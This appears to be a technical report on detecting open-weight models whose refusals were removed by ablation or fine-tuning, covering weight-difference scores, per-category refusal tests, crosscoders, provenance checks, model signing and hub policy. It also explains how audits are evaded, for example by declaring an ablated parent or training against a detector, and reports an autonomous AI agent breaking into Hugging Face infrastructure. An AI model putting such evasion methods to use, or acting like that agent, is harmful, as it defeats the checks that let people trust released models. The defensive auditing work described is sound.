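The 13 copies in the first two rows have the footprint that the ablation formula predicts. Abliterlitics gathered all 23 copies as ablated variants, but it classifies 16 as ablations, three as ablation followed by fine-tuning, and four as neither. Two of those four are fine-tunes that imitate the reasoning of Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

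One of the four copies differs from the original in 40 tensors, all of them attention-output or MLP-down matrices. Its maker used the same kind of edit as ablation, but to reduce hedging and neutral answers instead of refusals. It complied with 33.5% of harmful requests, against 30.8% for the original. An auditor who looked only at which matrices had changed would wrongly conclude that its refusals had been removed.

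All four copies in the group with 294 changed tensors have the same footprint, but one, a reasoning fine-tune, complied with 34.5% of harmful requests, and another, an ablated model later trained for role-play, complied with 95.5%. The footprint shows that both were trained, but not that the second was ablated first. Abliterlitics calls the group full fine-tunes, yet more than half of each model's tensors are unchanged. Full training would normally change more of them, although very small updates can disappear when software rounds the weights. The copies could also be merged LoRAs.

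Counting changed tensors without measuring the size of the changes can also mislead. Two of the copies differ from the original in the same 381 tensors, but one complied with harmful requests no more often than the original, while the other complied with 72.0% of them. The average change was 7.5 times larger in the second copy, though most of its 381 tensors had barely changed and a few contained nearly all of the edit.

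Two of the 23 copies are bit-for-bit identical and another pair is almost identical, so there are fewer than 23 independent examples. The identical copies complied with 397 and 394 of the 400 requests. Because their weights are the same, the difference of three came from the test itself.

Abliterlitics' comparison of the larger Gemma 4 12B includes the rank of each edit. Its ten ablated copies change between 12 and 620 of the model's 666 tensors. In five of them, more than 96% of the edit's energy lies along one direction in each matrix, as the ablation formula predicts. One of these five was made with a method that restores row lengths after ablation. Restoring row lengths lowers E1 in a two-by-two example, but it had almost no effect on E1 in this copy.

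The other five are less clear-cut. One edit covered 329 tensors across all 48 layers, which suggests training, but 94% of its energy still lay along the strongest direction. Another changed 620 tensors by an undisclosed method, and Abliterlitics says the result resembles retraining. The page's two columns for the share of energy along a single direction should agree, given their definitions, but they show 60% and 28% for this model, and 19% and 94.5% for another. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the spectra of these two models are poor evidence of how they were made.

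The comparison also includes two merged LoRAs of rank two. Their updates were about a tenth of the smallest step the file's 16-bit number format could typically represent, so most weights rounded back to their original values and a few jumped by a full step. The rounding added noise in many directions, so an auditor would not find a clean low-rank update. Abliterlitics found that the two strongest directions held 63% of the measured energy in one copy and 77% in the other, instead of nearly all of it.

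Abliterlitics concludes that rounding removed the edits and left the merged copies behaving much like the original. This may be overstated, because the two intended directions still stand out from the noise, so some of each edit survived. Abliterlitics also tested refusals only with the LoRAs loaded separately, so the merged files need their own behavioural test.

### Ablation followed by further training

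Training an ablated model can change its behaviour without removing the trace of ablation. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, using five models of 3 to 14 billion weights. They removed refusal by exact ablation in three Llama models and by a partial, layer-by-layer version in the other two. They then trained all the weights on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals.

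On average, the original models refused 90% of harmful prompts and the ablated ones 6%. After the instruction training, the average rose to 61%, and one model, SOLAR-10.7B, then refused slightly more often than it had before ablation. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset raised the average only to 7%. Glass and colleagues caution against treating this as a comparison of training methods, because the data and settings also differed.

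Glass and colleagues calculated what fraction of the original edit the later training had reversed, and found that the weights had hardly recovered. For exact ablation, this fraction equals the surviving share along r, the quantity used in the opposite-alignment test. It never exceeded 0.79% in 20 runs, half of which involved refusal and half an unrelated edit that shortened answers. Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the ablated direction as along a random one, but these changes were nearly at right angles to what the ablation had removed.

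This is the best evidence so far that an auditor could recognise ablation after the model has been trained further. The surviving share would still be close to 0, even if the number of changed matrices was typical of a fine-tune. E1 would be less reliable because it falls as the later training grows relative to the ablation.

The same result makes the weights a poor guide to whether refusals are still missing. Hurtado's hardened model, with an E1 of 1.0 and a refusal rate of 100%, looks like another example. Measuring activations might not fix this. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models had found other ways to refuse, but did not test whether the old direction still played a part. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran such a test on unablated models. Erasing Llama's refusal direction eliminated 69% of its refusals before training and only 6% after training with safety examples. If an ablated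 model regains refusals that also depend little on the old direction, ρ could remain low while E1 remains high, and the combined score would flag a model that refuses most harmful requests.

People can also combine the methods in the other order, using ablation to produce the training signal. The maker of the two Gemma LoRAs trained them to imitate a teacher whose refusals had been ablated. When Abliterlitics loaded one of these LoRAs on its own, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests, compared with 21.0% for the original. No one had applied the ablation formula to that model's weights, so an auditor would find a small low-rank update and no cancellation along r. The auditor could correctly identify the update as a LoRA, but would learn about the ablated teacher only from the maker's description.

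## Finding which refusals are missing

The audit score combines ρ, which averages over many kinds of harmful request, with E1, which comes from the weights alone. A high score suggests that a candidate refuses less than the original, but it doesn't show whether the candidate now answers every kind of harmful request or only some, such as questions about fraud. An auditor can find out by measuring refusal separately for each category of harm, or by looking for internal features that the original has and the candidate lacks.

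### Measuring each category

Hurtado's 500 harmful prompts cover illegal activity, cyberattacks, violence, chemical and biological weapons, fraud, harassment and privacy, but the audit pools them into a single gap. Because every harmful prompt has a harmless partner, an auditor could calculate a gap for each category from its own pairs, and then a separate ratio:

$$\rho_{\text{category}} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{category}}(\text{candidate})}{\text{gap}_{\text{category}}(\text{original})}$$

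The pooled gap is the average of the category gaps, weighted by the number of prompts in each, so a small category barely affects it. Suppose 20 of the 500 prompts concern biological weapons and every category has a gap of 5 in the original model. If the gap disappears for those 20 prompts and nothing else changes, the ρ for biological weapons is 0, but the pooled gap falls only to 4.8 and the pooled ρ to 0.96, so the model looks intact.

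Overall refusal rates hide changes in small categories in the same way. If the original refuses all 500 prompts and the candidate answers those 20, the rate falls only from 100% to 96%. The auditor also needs the original's refusal rate in each category, because few originals refuse everything.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of categories tested. If an auditor tests 11 categories independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless fine-tune will appear to have lost refusals in at least one category 43% of the time. The auditor should therefore retest any suspicious category with new prompts.

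Which refusals appear to be missing also depends on how a refusal is defined. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals as explicit or implied, and counts an answer that completes part of the task as partial compliance.

A modified model can lose some refusals and keep others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction into components and suppresses the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with each. Suppressing one set cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Suppressing another set cut refusals of questions about the model to 35% but left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

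But those percentages come from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. For answers about the model itself, most of the apparent loss was a change in wording. When a language model judged those answers, formal refusals had fallen only from 65% to 40%, and deflections had risen from 35% to 50%.

Partial removal also happens in ablated models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that ablation generally reduced refusals of harmful prompts, but models kept more of their refusals if their pre-training had combined several safety measures, such as filtered data and examples of refusals. The comparison pools the harmful prompts, so it doesn't show which refusals survived. Hurtado also published only a pooled ρ, and the category version remains untested on modified checkpoints.

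### Eleven directions with similar effects

A category's ρ depends on the direction along which the auditor measures it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al.) compares 11 categories of refusal, six of which concern safety or content policy. The others cover requests beyond the model's abilities, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

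This overlap allows a rough prediction about partial removal. If someone removes one category's direction and the auditor measures another category along its own direction, then within a single layer

$$\rho_{\text{other}} = 1 - (\text{cosine similarity})^2$$

The targeted category would fall to 0, while the others would fall only to between 0.64 and 0.84. The pooled ρ would drop moderately, which ordinary fine-tuning can also cause, but the targeted category would stand out in a breakdown by category.

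Joad and colleagues also tested how the directions affect behaviour, using 200 prompts chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. With some it stressed that it was not human, and with others it gave moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The refusal rates were similar partly because the model was refusing nearly everything, but under weaker steering the directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

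Adding a direction is therefore a poor way to check whether it belongs to a particular category. Removing directions produced larger differences. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Lowest and highest of all 11 | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
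| One direction from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most individual directions left the majority of refusals in place, while the mixed direction removed most of them. Someone who ablates a model using a narrow set of prompts could therefore produce a copy that still refuses most harmful requests and might pass a pooled test.

The individual percentages may be unreliable. The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse while 30% to 50% of some other kinds of refusal survive, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure for Gemma. The contrast between narrow and mixed directions is more trustworthy because it appears in all three models.

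These experiments used ordinary instruction-tuned models, not modified checkpoints from a model hub. The behaviour should still carry over to a checkpoint ablated along the same direction, because the researchers removed each direction at every layer, which has the same effect as ablating the weights. They did not test whether an auditor could detect the removal.

### Comparing features with a crosscoder

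Category tests can find only the losses an auditor thinks to look for. A crosscoder can reveal differences without a list of categories. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in a 2024 note in their Transformer Circuits Thread, as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It expresses the activations of two models using one shared dictionary of features. For any piece of text, each feature j has a single strength, f, but a separate output vector, d, for each model. Leaving out a constant term,

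$$h_{\text{original}} \approx \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{original}}, \qquad h_{\text{candidate}} \approx \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{candidate}}$$

where h is a model's activation. Training adjusts the dictionary so that a small number of features at a time can reproduce both models' activations. If a feature is useful only for the original, its vector for the candidate shrinks towards zero. An auditor can therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

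$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{original}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{candidate}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{original}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{candidate}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

A feature with lengths of 2 in the original and 0.1 in the candidate scores 0.975, and one with lengths of 2 and 1.8 scores 0.55. Features that score 0.9 or more usually count as exclusive to one model, and those that score 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared. A feature whose length in the candidate is half that in the original scores 0.75, so an auditor looking for partial removal should also examine features that score between 0.6 and 0.9.

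*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) used this method to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Its crosscoder, trained on activations from a middle layer, had 73,728 features, of which 134 were exclusive to the chat model. An older training method had produced 3,176 apparently exclusive features, but about two thirds of those were also present in the base model.

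The researchers describe five of the 134 features as related to refusal. One activates strongly on "How to build a bomb?" but not at all on three other sensitive prompts. Another responds to stereotypes about nationality or gender but not to the bomb question. A third activates after the model has already refused.

To check that two of these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues amplified each one while asking the chat model how to make cheese. With the feature for harmful instructions amplified, the model said it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes amplified, it warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases it went on to discuss making cheese anyway.

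A crosscoder can also isolate a single kind of refusal when comparing unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Running the comparison on a modified copy

An auditor could train a crosscoder on an original model and a candidate in the same way, running both on the same conversations, including harmful requests from many categories. The auditor would then select the features exclusive to the original and read the texts that activate them most strongly. If a feature activated mainly on requests for malware, the auditor could add it back to the candidate's activations and check whether the candidate started refusing those requests again.

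The conversations should include the models' usual chat formatting, because 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma were active mainly on formatting tokens.

Ablation should be relatively easy to detect. If the candidate's activations have no component along r, a feature that points mainly along r can contribute almost nothing to them, so it should appear as exclusive to the original. A fine-tuned copy might keep the feature but no longer activate it on harmful requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one used in different contexts, and the same ambiguity would apply to features that seem to be missing.

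A standard crosscoder may also overlook narrow changes, such as the removal of refusals. Minder and colleagues compared each of two models with a narrow fine-tune of it, one for medicine and the other for reasoning, and found no features exclusive to either fine-tune.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves most of the crosscoder's dictionary for features that explain the difference between the two models' activations. The method also has each model answer ordinary prompts, then runs both models on both sets of answers. In tests on ten fine-tuned models with known changes, it found a feature that influenced the new behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder.

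Some of these models, which come close to the case an auditor cares about, are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. This training made them misbehave in other areas too. The method found one feature for harmful behaviour and another for refusal. Increasing the refusal feature made the models refuse even harmless requests, and decreasing it made them comply with harmful ones. But this feature covers refusal in general, so an auditor could not use it to identify which category of refusal was missing.

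As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama. Every feature in the part of the dictionary reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally present in both models. That is reassuring, but an auditor would also need to know what the method finds when a copy has changed for harmless reasons.

A simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up to the Gemma work, this finds many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder does.

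All of these methods rely on features that may not represent the model faithfully, a weakness described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Minder and colleagues measured this by using their crosscoder to make the base model's activations more like the chat model's. Over full responses, the features closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce closed slightly more. A missing refusal could be in that part. But on the first few tokens of a response, where chat models usually begin a refusal, the features closed 78% of the gap.

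Crosscoders also take far more computing time than the other checks. For Gemma 2 2B, collecting activations took about eight hours per model on a data-centre GPU, and training took another ten. An auditor would need to train a new crosscoder for each candidate, so the method suits a close look at a few suspicious models. No one appears to have published a crosscoder comparison of an original model and a copy with its refusals removed.

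### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that complies with a harmful request may still represent that request as harmful. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this separation by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", and it normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed that answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

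According to the researchers' conference slides, the model normally answered "Certainly" for a harmful request, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". The researchers conclude that the direction mainly prompts words that express refusal, regardless of how the model assesses the request.

An auditor could therefore measure two gaps, one for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and one for refusal at the end of the whole prompt. If a candidate complies with harmful requests, the two gaps suggest different explanations:

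| Harmfulness gap | Refusal gap | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Reduced | The model still represents the request as harmful, but the signal to refuse has weakened |
| Reduced | Reduced | The change also affected how the model represents harm, or damaged the model more generally |
| Intact | Intact | The model stops refusing later, for example during written reasoning, or refusal depended on another direction |

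These explanations are predictions, and nobody appears to have tested them as a diagnostic. The first or third explanation might apply to DarkIdol, which kept a wide separation between harmful and harmless prompts but rarely refused.

Category measurements may work differently for the two gaps. Zhao and colleagues report, in a summary of their work, that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. The 11 distinct refusal directions don't necessarily contradict this, because they also cover refusals unrelated to safety, and the safety-related ones were closer together. An auditor should probably compute a separate harmfulness direction for each category, even if a shared refusal direction is adequate.

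Hurtado suggests that measuring harmfulness could flag a checkpoint that has escaped ρ. This would be useful only alongside evidence that the checkpoint answers harmful requests, because the harmfulness signal is present in intact models and largely survives in models retrained to comply.

The evidence that the harmfulness signal survives comes from fine-tuned models, and nobody seems to have run the same test on ablated checkpoints. Where the harmfulness and refusal directions barely overlap, ablation should leave most of the signal intact. At Llama 2's cosine similarity of about 0.1, removing the refusal direction would leave about 99% of the harmfulness gap within a layer. But *HARC* (2026) shows that the overlap varies with depth, and that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers. Ablation could therefore weaken the signal more in earlier layers, including the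 middle ones that Hurtado measures.

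## Choosing and trusting the original to compare against

E1, ρ and most of the other measurements compare a candidate with its original, so their reliability depends on the auditor choosing the right original. Many uploaders name the model they started from, but some leave it out, and someone hiding a modification could name the wrong one.

### Finding the parent

The auditor can start with the model's page, where Hugging Face lets uploaders declare a parent model. The auditor can then check the declaration against the candidate's configuration file, which gives the number of layers, the length of the activation vectors and the size of the vocabulary. Ablation and fine-tuning normally leave all of these unchanged, and they also tend not to change the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If several of these differ, the declared parent is probably wrong.

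These checks are better at identifying a model's family than its exact release. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have matrices of the same shapes, as do the base and chat versions of most models. To choose between possible parents, the auditor can subtract each one's weights from the candidate's and see which leaves the smallest difference. If the candidate is a light fine-tune of the parent, the squared norm of the difference is a tiny fraction of either model's squared norm. If the two models are unrelated and have weights of similar size, it is about twice either model's squared norm.

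Cisco's Model Provenance Kit automates much of this by comparing architecture, tokenizers and five measurements of the weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the weight measurements still reflect a model's ancestry after another company has trained it further. The study used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which began as Qwen or Llama models. For each one, it counted how many of the most similar models in a large catalogue were Qwen models. It also tried a method from the company VAIL, which compares models' outputs on fixed inputs.

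| Starting point of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. But with VAIL's method, the models built on NVIDIA's own weights also resembled Qwen more than expected from the catalogue average. One possible reason is that NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which can make models behave alike even when they share no weights.

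Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as evidence of ancestry, not as proof. They accept a parent only if official documentation names it and the method of derivation, if someone has verified the checkpoints, or if an authoritative third party has analysed them. Their test also measures average resemblance between families, so it doesn't show how often the kit would pick the right parent for a single upload.

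### Refusal directions as fingerprints

A model's refusal direction can help identify its family. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, ran models on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and computed a refusal direction at the final token in each of the middle 90% of layers. They averaged these directions into one vector per model, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity. With only 500 prompts, the vector was almost the same.

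They tested seven original models with 2 to 70 billion weights, along with popular modified versions from Hugging Face.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy and original | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA and original | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tune and original | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merge and original | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Two models with refusals removed | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Independently trained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

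In a larger test, all 76 modified models matched their own family better than any of the five others. Most of these families are easy to tell apart because their activation vectors have different lengths. Gemma 2B's have 2,048 numbers, Qwen2.5 7B's have 3,584 and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096, so the configuration files alone would separate these three. Cosine similarity is defined only for vectors of equal length, and Xu and Sheng give no rule for comparing vectors of different lengths.

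They suggest that a drop in similarity to about 0.5 could also mean someone has tampered with a model's safety training. Two models are weak evidence for this, and other changes can lower the similarity further. A pruned Llama, in which many weights had been set to zero, had a similarity of 0.29 to 0.34 with other models derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

The choice of original may also have affected the result. The two models with refusals removed are versions of Llama 3, but the only Llama of that size among the listed originals is Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng compared across the two releases, the mismatch could have caused some of the drop. But ablation probably explains most of the drop, because Messenger found a similar average of 0.45 between an ablated Llama 3.1 8B and its true original.

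An auditor looking for the parent of a model that may have lost its refusals would do better with a fingerprint that doesn't depend on refusal. Two earlier methods, HuRef and REEF, compare weights and activations more generally. Both identified the correct family in all 48 test cases, as did Xu and Sheng's method.

### Removal as a failure of identity

Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, argues that removing a model's refusals makes it a different model, even if it seems familiar to its users. Valid credentials for the file, the server and the AI agent that uses the model would not reveal that someone had altered the weights, so Coslett proposes also checking the model's "structural identity". *Beneath the Character* (2026), an earlier paper in the same series, describes structural identity as a geometric property of the trained weights that is unique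 to each model.

Coslett measured published checkpoints from two model families, made with several removal tools, and found that they deviated from the expected identity by between 7.6 and more than 2,300 times the limit for accepting a model as unchanged. However, a failed identity check shows only that someone changed the weights, which a harmless fine-tune also does. In a further test on four families, a stricter version of the instrument still caught the known positives, but this result is not evidence about false alarms.

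### Comparing with the wrong relative

An audit can still work after an honest mistake about the original. When Hurtado compared an ablated Qwen3 chat model with the pre-trained base model instead of the chat release, E1 fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which is still high enough to suggest ablation.

The weight difference in this comparison includes both the ablation and everything Qwen's developers changed when they turned the base model into a chat model. Suppose the ablation contributes an energy of 1 along one direction, and the chat training contributes 0.3 spread thinly over many others. E1 is then 1/1.3, or about 0.77. If the chat training contributed as much energy as the ablation, E1 would fall to about 0.5. A more heavily trained chat model could therefore give a lower, less reassuring E1.

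This test shows that E1 can tolerate the mistake, but Hurtado doesn't report ρ for it. ρ may be more fragile, because some base models barely separate harmful from harmless prompts, and dividing by such a small gap could make an ablated candidate look normal. The opposite-alignment test should be more reliable. If the auditor has the right r, an exactly ablated candidate has no component along it, so the surviving share is 0 whichever relative supplies the comparison weights.

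A dishonest choice is much more damaging. If an uploader names another ablated model as the original, most of the ablation cancels out in the subtraction, and the candidate's gap along the refusal direction looks normal because the reference has lost most of its gap too. Hurtado tried this with two checkpoints, which had ρ values of 0.69 and 0.73, and both escaped detection. In the extreme case, an uploader could submit the candidate as its own original, which would give a weight difference of zero and a ρ of exactly 1. An auditor can use the uploader's declaration to decide where to look, but has to obtain the original independently.

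Hurtado suggests also auditing the declared parent, which might expose an ablated model falsely presented as an original. This is untested, and auditing the parent requires another trusted original to compare it against.

### Signed originals

The most direct solution is for developers to sign their releases. A developer computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the list came from the developer, and use the hashes to check that the files haven't changed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common standard for this, developed by an industry group on software security.

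NVIDIA signs models before publishing them in NGC, its catalogue, and users can verify them with the company's public certificate. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing standard, NVIDIA signs all of its own models in the catalogue. Soon after the standard's launch, HiddenLayer also reported that Google was prototyping its use. IBM signs its Granite models but still describes the feature as experimental.

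NVIDIA's and IBM's signatures don't cover the original Llama, Qwen and Gemma releases, which most published detection tests rely on. For an unsigned release, an auditor can download the files from the developer's official account and record their hashes, but this means trusting the hub and the security of the account. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a registry's own security controls are not a substitute for signatures, because the guarantees those controls provide don't automatically carry over when software moves between distribution systems. This matters for open-weight models, which people often copy from one site to another.

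Signing may spread slowly unless hubs encourage it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures and dedicated tools improved their quality. Maintainers who started signing also tended to continue.

A signature identifies the original but doesn't show where a modified copy came from. Hurtado also suggests attested lineage, in which secure hardware certifies a record of a model's training history. This record could link a copy to its parent. Neither a signature nor a lineage record would show that the original refused harmful requests.

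### Quantised and converted files

Quantising or converting a model file changes its hash, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Fall Risk AI's *Trustfall Lite*, a tool that compares local files with a signed registry of model hashes, labels any mismatch an "unknown variant". This label could apply to an ablated model or an ordinary conversion.

If a format conversion involves no rounding, the auditor can load both files and check that the weights are identical. Quantisation is harder to check because it changes the weights. If the uploader states which tool and settings they used, the auditor may be able to quantise the signed original in the same way and compare hashes. A match would show that the upload is the original with no changes other than quantisation, but a mismatch could come from a different software version.

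Activations are more stable. Messenger's 4.4% drift in a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B was on harmful content, where separation fell from 5.67σ to 5.42σ, well within AMS's 20% limit. The uncensored Dolphin 2.9 scored 1.32σ before and after quantisation. Xu and Sheng found similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 for quantised copies of seven models, so ρ should also be fairly stable under quantisation.

Rounding affects the weight difference more. It can bring E1 close to 0, but r can still be the strongest output vector if the rounding errors are small enough. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and the original writes as strongly along r as along any other direction. Ablating r then removes 1/4,096 of the matrix's energy, or about 0.024%. Suppose also that rounding to 4 bits adds errors with 1% of the matrix's energy. If these errors are independent, their strongest direction has only about 4/4,096 of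 their total energy, or about 0.001% of the matrix's energy. The ablation is about 25 times stronger, so r should still come first, and the shared-direction test could confirm it. Real rounding errors are not fully independent, because quantisation usually scales weights in blocks, so this approach needs testing on real files.

### Checks that need no original

If no trustworthy original exists, an auditor can fall back on AMS's Tier 1, which uses only the model's own separation. Hurtado reports that Tier 1 missed an ablated Qwen2.5 1.5B that Tier 2 caught by comparing it with a baseline. Measuring more layers doesn't solve the problem. Messenger compared an ablated Gemma 2 9B with the official release across most of the network and found nearly identical separations. Both models had their lowest value at the same layer, 3.12σ for the ablated copy and 3.21σ for the official model, so a threshold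 low enough to pass the official model would almost certainly pass the ablated copy too.

WeightWatch also had uneven results without an original model to compare against, probably because the strongest directions in the full weights reflect everything the model has learned, not just the latest change.

Exact ablation leaves one trace that can be detected without comparing the model to an original. An ablated matrix produces no output along r, so at least one of its singular values is zero. In the earlier worked example, the second row of the ablated matrix, (−1.44, 0.24), is −0.75 times the first, (1.92, −0.32). But large intact matrices can also have singular values close to zero, and rounding can turn an exact zero into a small number. This may be why a detector that looked for this trace performed poorly in *Cleave*.

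### Reading a clean result

A clean result means the audit found no trace of removal relative to a particular original. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a checkpoint has lost its refusals, a clean result lowers that probability to about 10%, given Hurtado's held-out rates of 90% detection and 11% false positives.

That estimate assumes the original is genuine and the checkpoint resembles the public uploads in Hurtado's test. An owner who trains a model against a known detector can bring both scores into the normal range while the model still answers harmful requests. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when the owner has a reason to hide the removal.

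An auditor who publishes a clean result should include the hash of the original so others can check the comparison. If the candidate's files match the developer's signed hashes, the candidate is the original release, and the auditor doesn't need E1 or ρ.

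## How model hubs and deployers can use the checks

A model hub must decide how to treat many thousands of uploads, mostly from people it knows little about. A deployer, a company or person who runs a model for others to use, decides about one model at a time and can examine it closely. Both can use E1, ρ and the other measurements. How they should act on the results depends on the hub's rules, how common removal is, and what the model is for.

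### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face does not appear to ban a model merely because someone has removed its refusals. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from the terms archive ConductAtlas, records the restricted content clause of Hugging Face's policy as of May 2026. The clause bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", along with content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The first ban depends on purpose, so it usually wouldn't cover a general-purpose chat model with its refusals removed. The second is harder to apply, because such a model writes malicious code only if a user asks for it.

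According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Someone who removes a model's refusals and takes no other precautions might breach that duty, even without advertising a harmful purpose. ConductAtlas also notes that Hugging Face can restrict a model case by case, even if it does not clearly fall into a listed category.

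Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use uncensored models, read the policy more strictly and treat uploading such a model as a violation. They identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and counted 1,916 of them (16.5%) as flagged for breaking the rules because their pages had the tag "Not For All Audiences". But according to Hugging Face's instructions, any user can propose the tag and the repository's owner decides whether to accept it. Visitors must then click through a warning to see the page. The 16.5% is therefore better evidence of how uploaders label their models than of how often Hugging Face enforces its policy.

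Enforcement in 2026 roughly followed the distinction between a model's abilities and its purpose, but not consistently. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face took down an ablated version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The ablated version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other ablated GLM-5.3, which had a more neutral name, was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. Removing only the first would fit a rule about purpose, but other models marketed for offensive security also stayed up, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on generating ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

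### The case for and against hosting these models

Determined criminals can remove refusals themselves, so hosting a modified model doesn't give them anything they could not get otherwise. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is still a gap between that and distributing such models to everyone. The gap matters more as the originals improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

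Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models and classed 43 as offering malicious services. Thirty-seven of the applications offered sexual role-play, which is often legal, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers had searched directories for applications advertised as uncensored, so the sample is skewed towards these uses. When they instead searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, they found 229 applications, only 14 of them built for services they considered malicious. Most of the rest were ordinary chat programs that people run on their own computers.

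Security teams have a reason to want fewer refusals, because they work with the same material that attackers use. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company.

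This episode is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for hosting models without refusals. The team used Z.ai's unmodified release of GLM-5.2, and that was enough. Hugging Face also said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident.

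Researchers use ablated models as controls. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, wanted to know whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. A model that gives poor answers in Thai may simply be bad at Thai, so they compared each of four large models with an ablated copy of itself. The prompts sounded sensitive but were harmless, and the researchers translated them from English into five other languages. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which answer was more helpful. For a language L, the cost of safety training is

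$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{the judge prefers the ablated copy's answer} \mid L)$$

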